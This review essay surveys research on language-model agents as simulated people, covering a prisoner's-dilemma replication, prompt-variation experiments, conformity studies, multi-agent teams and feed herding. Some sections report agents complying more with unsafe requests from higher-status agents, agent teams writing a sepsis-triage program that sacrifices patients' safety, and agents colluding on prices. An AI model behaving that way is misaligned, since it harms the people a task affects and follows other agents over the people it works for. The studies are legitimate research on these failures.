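Agent-based modelling had trouble with validation long before language models. Modellers often chose the agents' rules because they seemed sensible, and a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Other researchers could rarely replicate the results, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make validation harder, even though they seemed to help by making the agents more realistic.

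Nobody can directly read the rule that a language-model agent follows. The model may also exaggerate stereotypes when playing a member of a group, and it may behave erratically in situations unlike its training data. Such erratic behaviour is a problem because researchers particularly want to simulate situations with no precedent.

Another problem is that language models are trained on text that includes social science. If a simulated network develops echo chambers, interactions among the agents may have caused them, or the model may be reproducing the many descriptions of echo chambers in its training data. Older agent-based models did not have this problem because they were not trained on text.

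Cost discourages researchers from running a simulation many times under different settings. Larooij and Törnberg give an example with 100 agents that each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to the model. With 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, one run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on GPT-4.1. Testing two parameters at ten values each, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives half a million for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its own prices.) Most of the 35 papers relied on a single run, so readers cannot tell whether their results are stable or due to chance.

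### A benchmark with human players

In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues published a much stricter comparison. They started from the experiment in *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) and replaced each human player with a language-model agent.

The experiment placed 625 players on a 25-by-25 lattice whose opposite edges join, so that everyone had four neighbours, and 604 players on a heterogeneous network, where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In every round, each player made one choice that applied to all their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour chose and earned. People cooperated at similar levels on both networks, although theorists had expected the heterogeneous one to promote cooperation. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), a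 later analysis of the same data, reports that cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% and then stayed roughly constant.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues kept the networks, payoffs and number of rounds. They called the choices GREEN and BROWN to make the model less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent in the prompt that its neighbours were human, which substantially affected its behaviour. They also told it that its objective was to maximise its earnings and, elsewhere, that it was not expected to behave in any particular way. Those instructions conflict, and the results depend on this prompt as much as on the model.

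### Choosing one model out of nine

Nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families played the same game on the lattice, but their levels of cooperation differed markedly. Even versions of two Llama models with altered safety training behaved differently from the originals. Llama4:16x17b, a version of Meta's Llama 4, came closest to the human average, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the main analyses.

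Choosing the closest of nine models was sensible, but it weakens the average curve as evidence. If each model independently had a 10% chance of coming that close by luck, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The real chances are unknown, but selecting the best of nine will overstate how good the match is.

A fairer test uses data that played no part in the choice. The heterogeneous network provides such data, but it is an easy test because people cooperated about as much there as on the lattice. The control games are a harder test. In these games, the experimenters rewired the connections at random every round but kept each player's number of neighbours the same. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated and the standard deviation across players.

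| | People: mean | People: spread | Agents: mean | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lattice, fixed** | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| **Heterogeneous, fixed** | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
| **Lattice, rewired** | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| **Heterogeneous, rewired** | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

People cooperated about eight percentage points less in the rewired games on both networks. The agents cooperated five points less on the lattice, but five points more on the heterogeneous network. The agents' average in the last row is therefore fairly close to the human one even though it changed in the opposite direction. The study reports repeated runs only for the fixed networks, so this reversal needs replication.

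The match over time is also weaker than the correlation suggests. On the fixed lattice, the human and simulated curves had a correlation of 0.61, but any two curves that start high, fall and level off will correlate to some extent. When the researchers correlated the changes from one round to the next, which removes most of that shared shape, the correlation was 0.28. However, they ran both fixed-network games 20 times and got similar errors, which is more than most of the studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review did.

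Evidence that models are not interchangeable goes back at least to 2024, when Ma had ten models from five families play dictator games (*Can Machines Think Like Humans?*). Each model played 10,000 times, each time with a random persona that had an age, sex, income, occupation and personality type. Ma then estimated how each trait affected giving and compared the direction of each effect with the consensus of human studies.

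The same trait could have opposite effects in different models. Personas with higher household incomes gave more in both Gemma models but less in the larger Qwen model. Effects also varied with size within the Llama 3.1 family, where introverted personas gave less than extraverted ones in the largest and smallest models but more in the middle one. The largest Llama model's results matched the human studies on 10 of 14 factors, while GPT-4o's matched on only two. Some effects may be missing in small models because there was too little usable data, since the smallest Qwen model gave arithmetically consistent answers in only 5% of its trials.

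Those models are now old, but the later study also found that the choice of model matters a great deal. In that study, telling agents that they were high-school students, giving them a gender, or doing both barely changed the group's behaviour. This doesn't contradict Ma, because these one-line personas are much less detailed than his, and a trait can affect individuals without changing the group average.

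### The same average from different players

Very different mixtures of individuals can produce similar group averages. For example, in one population 30% of players might always cooperate and 70% never do, while in another everyone cooperates at random 30% of the time. Both average about 30% cooperation, but they differ once players who defected in both of the first two rounds are excluded. Cooperation in the first population rises to 100%. In the second, about half the players are excluded, and the rest continue to cooperate 30% of the time.

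In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010), which supplied the payoffs for this game, many human players mostly defected, a smaller number mostly cooperated, and a large group's choices depended on those of others. The simulated players on the lattice varied much less, with a spread of 0.069 against 0.170 for people. The second-best model, qwen3:32b, also produced too little variety, as did Llama 4 when the researchers gave its agents different levels of randomness.

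*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the general concerns about such simulations. It is not very surprising here, because all 625 agents were copies of one model with nearly the same instructions and differed mainly in what their neighbours had done. On the fixed heterogeneous network, where positions are less alike, the agents' spread rose to 0.148, close to the human figure. People varied widely in all four games. This suggests that people already differed before they played, while most of the agents' differences came from their positions in the network.

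Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the full distributions. They ranked the players in each population from least to most cooperative, paired them off by rank, and averaged the gaps:

W₁ = (1/N) Σ |Pₖ(people) − Pₖ(agents)|

Here Pₖ is the cooperation rate of the player at rank k, and N is the number of players. On the fixed lattice, the distance between the agents and people was 0.101. The researchers also simulated players who ignored their neighbours and all cooperated at random at the human average rate. These random players were closer to people, at 0.085. This is a poor result for the language model, even though the random players started with the right average and the agents were not given it. The random players were also closer to people than the agents were in two of the other three games.

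Simulated coin-flippers are 0.085 from the human players, close to the 0.081 of the paper's best simulation. The paper takes this as a sign that independent behaviour around the average largely explains human variety on the lattice. That seems wrong, because if people were identical coin-flippers, their distance from simulated ones would be close to zero. A better reading is that neither the agents nor the coin-flippers come near the variety of the human players.

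### How players respond to their neighbours

The strictest comparison concerns conditional cooperation, the probability that a player cooperates given what the player and the neighbours did in the previous round. In the human experiment, people were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had just cooperated and if they had themselves. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) calls such players "moody conditional cooperators", and shows that a mixture of them with steady cooperators and defectors would cooperate equally on very different networks. This could explain why the shape of the network made so little difference to how much people cooperated.

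Like people, the agents were indifferent to the network, but they followed a different rule. Their responses to neighbours were often steeper than people's and did not follow the roughly straight lines in the human data. On the lattice, after an agent had defected, its response to its neighbours' cooperation sloped in the opposite direction from the human response. The typical error in the probability of cooperating was 24 percentage points after a defection and 40 after a cooperative move. Repeating the simulation 20 times gave consistent curves, so chance does not explain the mismatch.

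Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with programs that chose either colour with equal probability. On the lattice, this improved the distribution of cooperation rates and reduced the errors in conditional cooperation, though large errors remained. The correlation of round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47, but this rise may be partly noise, since averaging 20 runs without random agents gave 0.41.

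The paper's supplement includes results for larger shares of random agents. Lower values are better in every row except the last.

| Lattice, share of random agents | 0% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error in average curve** | 0.098 | 0.109 | 0.049 | 0.121 |
| **Distance between distributions** | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.119 |
| **Error in response after defecting** | 0.237 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.181 |
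| **Error in response after cooperating** | 0.397 | 0.255 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| **Correlation of changes** | 0.276 | 0.469 | 0.236 | 0.297 |

The paper presents a 20% share of coin-flippers as a balance between better timing and distortion at higher shares. On most of these measures, however, a majority of coin-flippers matches human behaviour better. This is partly because the language-model agents cooperated too rarely and coin-flippers cooperate half the time, so adding them raises the average cooperation rate. Mixing two kinds of player also widens the spread.

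In the row for responses after cooperating, the error is lowest when 90% of the players ignore their neighbours completely. A small error on this measure does not by itself show that simulated players use the same decision rules as humans, because it can come from players who have the right overall probability of cooperating but no social response. Researchers need to check the shape of the response as well as its distance from the human curve.

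### What the comparison can settle

The mismatch shows that these agents are not simply following the human rule with some noise added. Their average curve also cannot be used to explain why human cooperation declines, because the individual responses behind it differ from those of humans. An intervention that works through those responses, such as showing players more cooperative neighbours, could easily affect the two groups differently. The simulated population might still give a rough forecast of average cooperation in a very similar game, although on the fixed networks it was eight or nine points too low.

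Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested one model with one basic prompt and did not train it on human choices. Another model, or a population of deliberately varied agents, might still match people on the average, the spread and the conditional responses.

Even that would show generative sufficiency at several levels, not a shared mechanism. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the human data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity* fits a model in which players weigh their own gain against conformity. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) attributes the behaviour to learning from experience. Grujić and colleagues found that a model with a mixture of fixed player types agreed well with all their observations. If agents reproduced the human data perfectly, researchers still could not tell from the match which of these accounts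 is right.

The agents might also be using different information from people. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that people respond to their neighbours' actions and ignore their payoffs. The prompt gave the agents both, and the two are correlated because a neighbour earns more by defecting when others cooperate. An agent that copied high earners could therefore produce a response curve that looks like a reaction to choices. Researchers could test this in both people and agents by changing the displayed payoffs while keeping the displayed choices fixed.

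The model may also be drawing on memory of the human results, which were published in 2012 and may have been in its training data. The prompt uses colour names and avoids the label "prisoner's dilemma", but a model could still recognise the experiment from the payoffs, the 20-second limit for each choice and the button to click. The prompt also gives the current round number, so an agent that had learned that cooperation declines in such experiments could cooperate less as the number rises, whatever its neighbours did. Shuffling the round numbers would test this.

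## Changing roles and social cues in the prompt

Comparing agents with people shows how much their responses differ, but not what the agents were responding to. To find that out, researchers change the prompt and run the agents again. This method suits language models especially well because a researcher can give an agent the same history many times and change only one sentence, whereas a person would remember the earlier trials.

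### Estimating the effect of each input

In a factorial experiment, researchers vary several features of a prompt, called factors, and test the combinations of their values. When the participants are human, researchers assign them to combinations at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. They can keep everything else identical for a language model, leaving only the chance variation from random token selection. Randomising is still useful for details that could affect the results but aren't being studied, such as which of two options the prompt lists first.

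Suppose researchers vary the personalities of a guard and a prisoner, run 100 conversations for each combination, and record the percentage of toxic messages. These numbers are invented:

| | Peaceful prisoner | Rebellious prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| **Respectful guard** | 4% | 8% |
| **Abusive guard** | 30% | 50% |

Making the guard abusive adds 26 percentage points if the prisoner is peaceful and 42 if the prisoner is rebellious. The average, 34, is the guard's main effect. Making the prisoner rebellious adds 4 points or 20, depending on the guard, so its main effect is 12. The interaction is the extra 16 points that appear only when the guard is abusive and the prisoner rebellious. An equation can hold all of this, with A equal to 1 for an abusive guard and R equal to 1 for a rebellious prisoner (otherwise both are 0):

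toxicity = 4 + 26A + 4R + 16AR

Starting from the respectful guard and the peaceful prisoner, an experimenter who changed one personality at a time would see increases of 26 and 4 points. They would then predict 34% for changing both, but the actual figure is 50%. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used this one-at-a-time approach on a simulated technology forum, with ten conditions. Neutralising the wording of the personas changed toxicity the most, while temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, had little effect. This approach can find the settings that matter with few runs, but it cannot detect interactions between them.

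### The guard and the prisoner

Campedelli and colleagues' simulated prison is the best-known factorial experiment of this kind. The 2024 version produced 2,000 conversations, and the analysis covered the three models that kept to their roles (Llama 3, Orca 2 and Command-r). These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive.

The researchers measured persuasion by recording whether the prisoner achieved its goal, tried and failed, or never tried. They measured anti-social behaviour by running every message through ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier that detects toxic text, and an OpenAI moderation tool that scores harassment and violence.

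Persuasion depended mostly on what the prisoner wanted. Among prisoners who tried to persuade the guard, the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) were 9.3 times as high for an extra hour in the yard as for an escape. If 5% of escape requests succeeded, for example, about 33% of yard requests would. The guard's personality also mattered. Compared with a pair of agents without personalities, a respectful guard roughly doubled the odds for a rebellious prisoner and tripled them for a peaceful one, while an abusive guard cut them by more than three quarters for both. The analysis leaves out prisoners who never tried, which is a weakness because the goal may affect whether a prisoner tries. The remaining conversations for the two goals may therefore differ in other ways too.

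Toxicity depended mostly on the guard's personality and hardly at all on the prisoner's goal. Compared with leaving the personality blank, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10 points. A peaceful prisoner also raised it, by nearly 3 points, which the researchers took as a hint that submissiveness may encourage abuse.

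The experiment cannot estimate those four effects separately, because blank guards were paired only with blank prisoners. Adding 10 points to both guard effects and subtracting 10 from both prisoner effects leaves the predictions for all five personality combinations unchanged, but makes the peaceful prisoner appear to reduce toxicity by 7 points. The published guard effects add up to 0.129 and the prisoner effects to 0.128. Some statistical software produces this kind of match because, when many solutions fit equally well, it picks the one with the smallest coefficients. The data do identify the differences within each role, which are about 38 points between an abusive and a respectful guard and about 8 between a rebellious and a peaceful prisoner.

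Even the 38-point difference is not very surprising. Calling a guard abusive comes close to telling the model to write abuse, so the difference mostly shows that these models follow directions. More interestingly, toxic messages also appeared when the personalities were left blank. In an interview about the study, Campedelli said that this shows how roles and hierarchy alone can trigger bad outcomes. But every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so the experiment cannot attribute the toxicity to those roles or the hierarchy between them. Testing the claim would require conversations between equals in the same prison, or between unequal agents in another setting.

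In the study, the notice that mentioned the Stanford experiment had only a minor effect, so it does not explain why the agents were abusive. But a model could still recognise the experiment from the prison setting and the roles of guard and prisoner.

Anti-social behaviour usually stayed level through a conversation or peaked early, and seldom escalated. The researchers also tested whether one agent's toxicity helped to predict the other's next message, and found little sign that it did. This suggests that the opening prompts mattered more than the exchange, but the evidence is weak because the conversations were so short that the test would detect only strong reactions.

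The version published in 2025 added GPT-4.1, bringing the total to 240 scenarios and 2,400 conversations, of which Campedelli and colleagues analysed 1,600. They again found that the guard's personality drove toxicity and the prisoner's goal drove persuasion. The yard request was now 35 times as likely to succeed as an escape request (presumably also a ratio of odds), and an abusive guard reduced the prisoner's chances by 91%. This extends the result to a newer model, but it is not an independent replication because the same team used the same design.

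### Other hierarchies

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) used 14 unequal pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef. They also varied which agent had the higher status, which the prison study did not do. In one experiment, one agent tried to change the other's mind. In another, one agent made a request that the other should have refused. GPT-5 judged the outcomes.

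In all six models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, agents were 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more persuasive when they outranked their partner. They also complied with unsafe requests more often when these came from a superior, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. GPT-5's compliance, for example, rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. The agreement among models is stronger evidence than any single gap, because the gaps are small and the scoring is rough. The judge disagreed with human annotators in nearly a fifth of the sampled cases, so a slight tendency to score superiors differently could produce gaps of this size. The paper also reports two compliance rates, 7.9% and 6.9%, for Llama 3.1 70B in the same condition.

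Titles such as "bishop" have associations beyond rank, so a model might be acting out a stock character. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested this in a game where a dominant agent takes from a shared resource last, with no limit and full information. The experimenters replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" and kept every rule the same. GPT-4o-mini still exhausted the resource within about a round in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it for all 12 rounds in all five. Five runs are too few to rule out a small effect of the titles, but the titles clearly do not explain why one model exhausts the resource and the other preserves it. The paper attributes the outcomes to the structure of the game. The swap makes that explanation more plausible but does not show which rule is responsible. Testing that would require changing who moves last and what each agent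 sees.

Another precaution is to use several titles for each kind of power. *Belief in Authority* (2026) uses three roles for formal authority (judge, foreman, management), three for authority based on respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and three for expertise (specialist, expert, attorney). If only "attorney" sways other agents, the effect comes from that word rather than from expertise in general.

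### One edit can change several things

Calling a guard abusive changes one word in the prompt, but the model may also infer that the prison is badly run, that inspections are rare, and that the prisoner is right to be afraid. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes this as a more fundamental problem than sensitivity to wording. A model treats the prompt as a request for a plausible scenario, so changing one feature also changes the background assumptions.

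Someone who plans to use that exact prompt needs to know its total effect, including the effects of anything the model infers from it. But a social scientist who wants to know what an abusive guard would do in the same prison needs the background to stay fixed, and the experiment does not ensure that.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) proposes telling the model about the experimental design. In the prison, the prompt could say that a coin toss decided the guard's personality, so that the personality carries no information about the institution. In the paper, such prompts made simulations of human experiments more accurate. However, experimenters normally hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think they are expected to. A model that knows the design may likewise produce the usual result of such experiments.

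An instruction can also change behaviour in a way its author did not intend. Vijjini and colleagues defined authority bias in the prompt and asked the agents not to show it. GPT-5's persuasion rates fell from 15.7% to 1.6% for low-status persuaders and from 18.2% to 1.8% for high-status ones. The gap shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, which the paper describes as control over the bias. But high-status persuaders were still about 12% more successful than low-status ones, compared with about 16% before the instruction. The instruction seems to have made the agents hard to persuade whatever the persuader's status, and to have done little to reduce the relative advantage of high status.

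Repeating a prompt measures only the variation from random token sampling, so it does not show how much a result depends on the prompt's wording. Suppose a cue raises cooperation by 20 points in one wording and by 5 in another, but lowers it by 10 in a third. A thousand runs of the first wording would give a precise estimate of 20 points, although the average across the three wordings is 5. To generalise beyond one wording, researchers have to test several, as well as sampling repeated outputs from each. Most of the experiments described here used one wording per condition.

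*Alignment Backfire* (2026) simulated groups under mounting pressure to conform, in 16 languages, and reports that the effect of safety interventions reversed depending on the language. An effect measured only in English can therefore mislead. The result does not show how often rewording a prompt within one language would reverse an effect, because translation changes more than a paraphrase does.

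### Motives for following a majority

People follow a majority for at least two reasons. They may think the others know something, which psychologists call informational influence, or they may want acceptance and fear conflict, which is called normative influence. The behaviour looks the same either way, so experimenters try to separate the motives by changing circumstances that should affect only one of them.

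In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had agents vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives the agent a private preference, say for the apple, and reports that the others who were asked prefer the banana. There is no right answer. The peers' opinions are the same in every condition and only a sentence about the circumstances changes, so the repetition of "banana" cannot explain a difference between conditions.

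| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more, out of six |
|---|---|
| **Ballot is named, not secret** | 4 |
| **Named ballot, and the vote will count in a performance review** | 5 |
| **Named ballot, and the peers are regular teammates, not strangers** | 4 |
| **Peers have seen the room and noted its colours and lighting** | 5 |

The models reacted differently to these changes. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote counted in a review. Llama 3.1 8B did not react to any of the changes. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed in every run with a named ballot, so its conformity could not increase when the peers became teammates.

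Bito and colleagues interpret the first three rows as normative conformity. The named ballot is the best evidence for this, since making votes public gives the agent no information about the fruit. But the comparison prompt specifies a secret ballot, and no condition leaves this unspecified, so the secret ballot may have reduced conformity instead of the named one increasing it. The other two changes are more ambiguous because they give even an agent whose only goal is to choose well a reason to follow its peers. A performance review suggests that someone will judge the vote, and so that one fruit may be the better choice. With regular teammates, the agent has had a chance to learn their taste.

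The study also has fewer independent observations than votes. The researchers generated 120 votes per condition, but they ran three of the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token, and the two Llama models at 0.1. Most of the votes are therefore near-copies of a few answers. The published prompts also all concern the same fruit.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measured how much weight agents give to other people's judgments. In its legal task, an agent sees one feature of a case, which correctly indicates acquittal or conviction 55% of the time. It also sees the verdicts of one to three advisers, who are each right 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence should add or subtract the same amount, ln(0.55/0.45) or about 0.20, from the log-odds of conviction. The study estimated the weights by which the agents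 multiplied this amount, where a weight of 1 is correct.

Across nine models, the private evidence had a weight of 0.81 and the advisers had a weight of 1.55. When a case feature indicates acquittal and two advisers favour conviction, the correct probability of conviction is 55%, but the estimated weights give about 61%. The agents gave every source a weight below 1 in a medical task with 66.7% reliable evidence and in an investment task with 70% reliable evidence. The paper concludes that models mostly treat other people's opinions as evidence, but that high uncertainty adds a "normative-like" reliance on the crowd.

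However, the least reliable evidence always came with the legal task, so the extra weight on advisers may be due to the legal setting rather than to uncertainty. A model may also treat a legal expert's verdict as more informative than a single feature of the case, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. That would be informational influence based on a mistaken estimate of reliability. Testing all three levels of reliability in all three tasks would separate these explanations. The agents gave human and AI advisers almost identical weights, which the paper takes as a sign that they were following statistical patterns rather than responding to social identity.

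Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between options that included its favourite word and another candidate, first with no information about other participants and then after being told that they had all picked whichever of the two the model chose less often. With ten participants, the share of answers that matched the group rose by 49 percentage points if the other candidate was a word the model regularly produced by itself. The share rose by 30 points if the model had never produced the word but it was close in meaning to the favourite, and did not rise if the word had a very different meaning. Groups of ten had little more influence than groups of five.

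So conformity persists in current models, but mainly among answers that are already plausible for them. The experiment does not separate the effect of the social report from the effect of repeating the word, although repetition alone did not affect the distant words. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use the term "normative setting" for cases where the model adopts a word it never produced on its own, but they say this is a label, not a claim about social pressure.

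That caution should extend to the other two experiments. "Normative" means sensitivity to publicity and its consequences in one experiment, excess weight on advisers in another, and adopting an answer the model would not produce on its own in the third. A model could easily show one of these without the others. For example, an agent that over-trusts advisers in a secret ballot would count as normative by the second measure but not by the first. Each result still shows which inputs change the vote, whether or not "normative" is the right name for the effect. Testing whether the two kinds of conformity also differ inside the model would require examining its activations.

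### Responsibility in teams of agents

Roles also matter when agents do real work together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) changed the roles to look for the cause.

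In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. There are 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis, so treating t patients brings the average cost to 500 + 35t dollars. The budget therefore allows 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the cases, while catching 95% requires at least 27. The agents cannot meet both goals, and the experiment records which one they sacrifice.

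In one condition, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

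Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. Reviews of each coder's work did not reliably close it, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only partly and only in some models. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety specification and name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents across the models. Naming a safety lead without the specification was effective in three of the five models.

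In one of the unsuccessful changes, every coder was told in its prompt that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, whoever had caused it. Like the lead's prompt, this one mentions safety and gives permission to act, but it did not close the gap. Mentioning safety is therefore not enough, and it seems to matter that the job of keeping the system safe belongs to one agent.

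The researchers call the underlying problem diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. In transcripts from Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. But a coder in the team also had a narrower assignment than a single agent, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that staying within it can be sensible. An experiment closer to the human ones would give an agent the same task and files each time and change only the number of colleagues mentioned.

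The researchers used a mediation analysis to check whether these behaviours explain the gap between single agents and teams, which was 24 points across the models. When they compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the gap fell to 4 points, so the three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap. They also account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the safety document's, which suggests that the document works differently, perhaps by making each coder more cautious.

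This evidence is weaker than the experiment it builds on. The researchers assigned the team structure but not whether agents tested or fixed the program, and runs with a fix may have been more cautious in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. An experiment could resolve the question by forcing a full test of the program in a randomly chosen half of the team runs.

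The account also fits other tasks less well. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only in Opus 4.7. Combining the lead with the document still helped most, but the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points behind the single agent. In a third set of tasks, Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, and adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. All of these teams used Anthropic's models, so it is unknown whether naming a lead works as well with other models.

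## Changing the rules of interaction and modelling the group

Naming one coder as safety lead changed what a team of agents built, although their underlying model stayed the same. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to study such changes systematically. Their "agentic microphysics" treats the interaction rules, such as the turn order and what each agent can see, as part of the mechanism that produces a group's behaviour. Developers of multi-agent systems choose these rules, so if they know which rule causes a problem, they can often change it without retraining the model.

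### Growing a pattern from its rules

The method comes from agent-based modelling, where Joshua Epstein set the standard that nobody has explained how a social pattern emerges until they have produced it in a simulation. Because different rules can produce the same pattern, Pierucci and colleagues set three conditions for a good account of collective behaviour.

Suppose trading agents in a simulated market all end up charging high prices. An account of this result has descriptive adequacy if explicit rules of interaction are enough to produce it. For explanatory adequacy, the account must also identify the process that leads from the starting conditions to the high prices. A simulation whose prompts told the agents to keep prices up would fail this condition, because it would assume what it was meant to explain. For observational adequacy, the simulated result must match evidence from real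 trading agents in the respects that matter, such as how quickly prices rise or what makes them collapse.

The method has five stages. Researchers first choose a risk, such as price-fixing, and then hypothesise which local rules are enough to generate it. Third, they build a simulation with those rules and vary the rules to find thresholds. Fourth, they use the same simulation to test remedies, which may act on the model or on the rules. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on simulated markets in which telling agents not to collude could fail, while enforcement from outside the agents reduced collusion. Finally, researchers compare the simulation with data from deployed systems.

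### Position and popularity in a news feed

Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment on herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what other agents do. They built a feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents with no memory of earlier visits browsed 48 items, reshuffled before every visit, and decided which to endorse. Depending on the condition, the feed hid earlier endorsements, showed the actual number, or showed numbers the experimenters had planted.

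The agents chose almost exclusively from the first few positions in the feed. Visible endorsements affected their choices only among those top items. An item there with any endorsements was more likely to be chosen than one with none, but a larger number made no systematic difference. Items far down the feed got almost no endorsements, even when the feed displayed them as very popular. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that position determines which items an agent considers, and that popularity then influences its choice among them.

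Reshuffling isolates the effect of position well because it keeps the best items from always being at the top. But the paper doesn't name its models or report sample sizes or effect sizes, and the full study is an unpublished manuscript. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) provides better-documented evidence from a feed where ordinary posts also appeared in random order. Agents engaged with 85% of the posts at the top of the feed but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. Posts in the first three places received 70% of all actions.

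A strong preference for the top of the feed does not by itself make agents herd. Suppose every agent endorses the top three of 48 items. If the program reshuffles the feed for each visit, every item has a one in 16 chance of an endorsement per visit, and the totals even out. The agents would converge on the same items if they all saw the same order, especially if the platform ranked items by endorsements, because the first few items endorsed would stay at the top. The threshold effect would not sustain herding in a shuffled feed either, since it stops favouring particular items once every item has an endorsement. The experiment therefore identifies a property of individual agents that could cause herding under a different ranking rule. Comparing a shuffled feed with one ranked by popularity would test this.

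Liu and Zhang (2026) argue in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that agents take in only part of what they are exposed to, so the group pools less information than a map of who can see whom would suggest. In their simplified mathematical model, narrow attention causes herding, and adding agents stops helping beyond a certain point because the group still relies on a limited number of independent opinions.

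### Calculating the group from one agent's choices

Some researchers try to calculate what a group will do by measuring how a single agent responds to every situation it could meet in the group, then working out what happens when many such agents interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a naming game with two possible words, such as "her" and "his".

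In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents pick a word at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent then sees what the other picked. The prompt includes the agent's last five encounters but not the fact that the agent belongs to a population, so the agents have no instruction to establish a common convention.

The calculation starts with a list of every memory an agent could have. After h encounters, the memory is

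M = {a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aₕ, bₕ}

where each a is a word the agent used and each b is the word its partner used. An encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters.

For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded q(M), the probability that it would choose the first word. They needed only the model's output probabilities, not its activations, so they could include OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o.

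The resulting table can replace the model in simulations. A program draws two agents, picks their words with the probabilities in the table, adds the outcome to both memories and deletes the oldest entry if a memory is full. This takes so little computation that very large populations can be simulated. Flint and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, tested the replacement on Microsoft's Phi-4 with memories of three encounters. They compared the table with 1,000 generated answers for each of 64 memories and found a significant difference at the 5% level in four cases, when chance alone would produce about three. Groups of live agents also settled on each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

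For a very large population, an equation replaces the random draws:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

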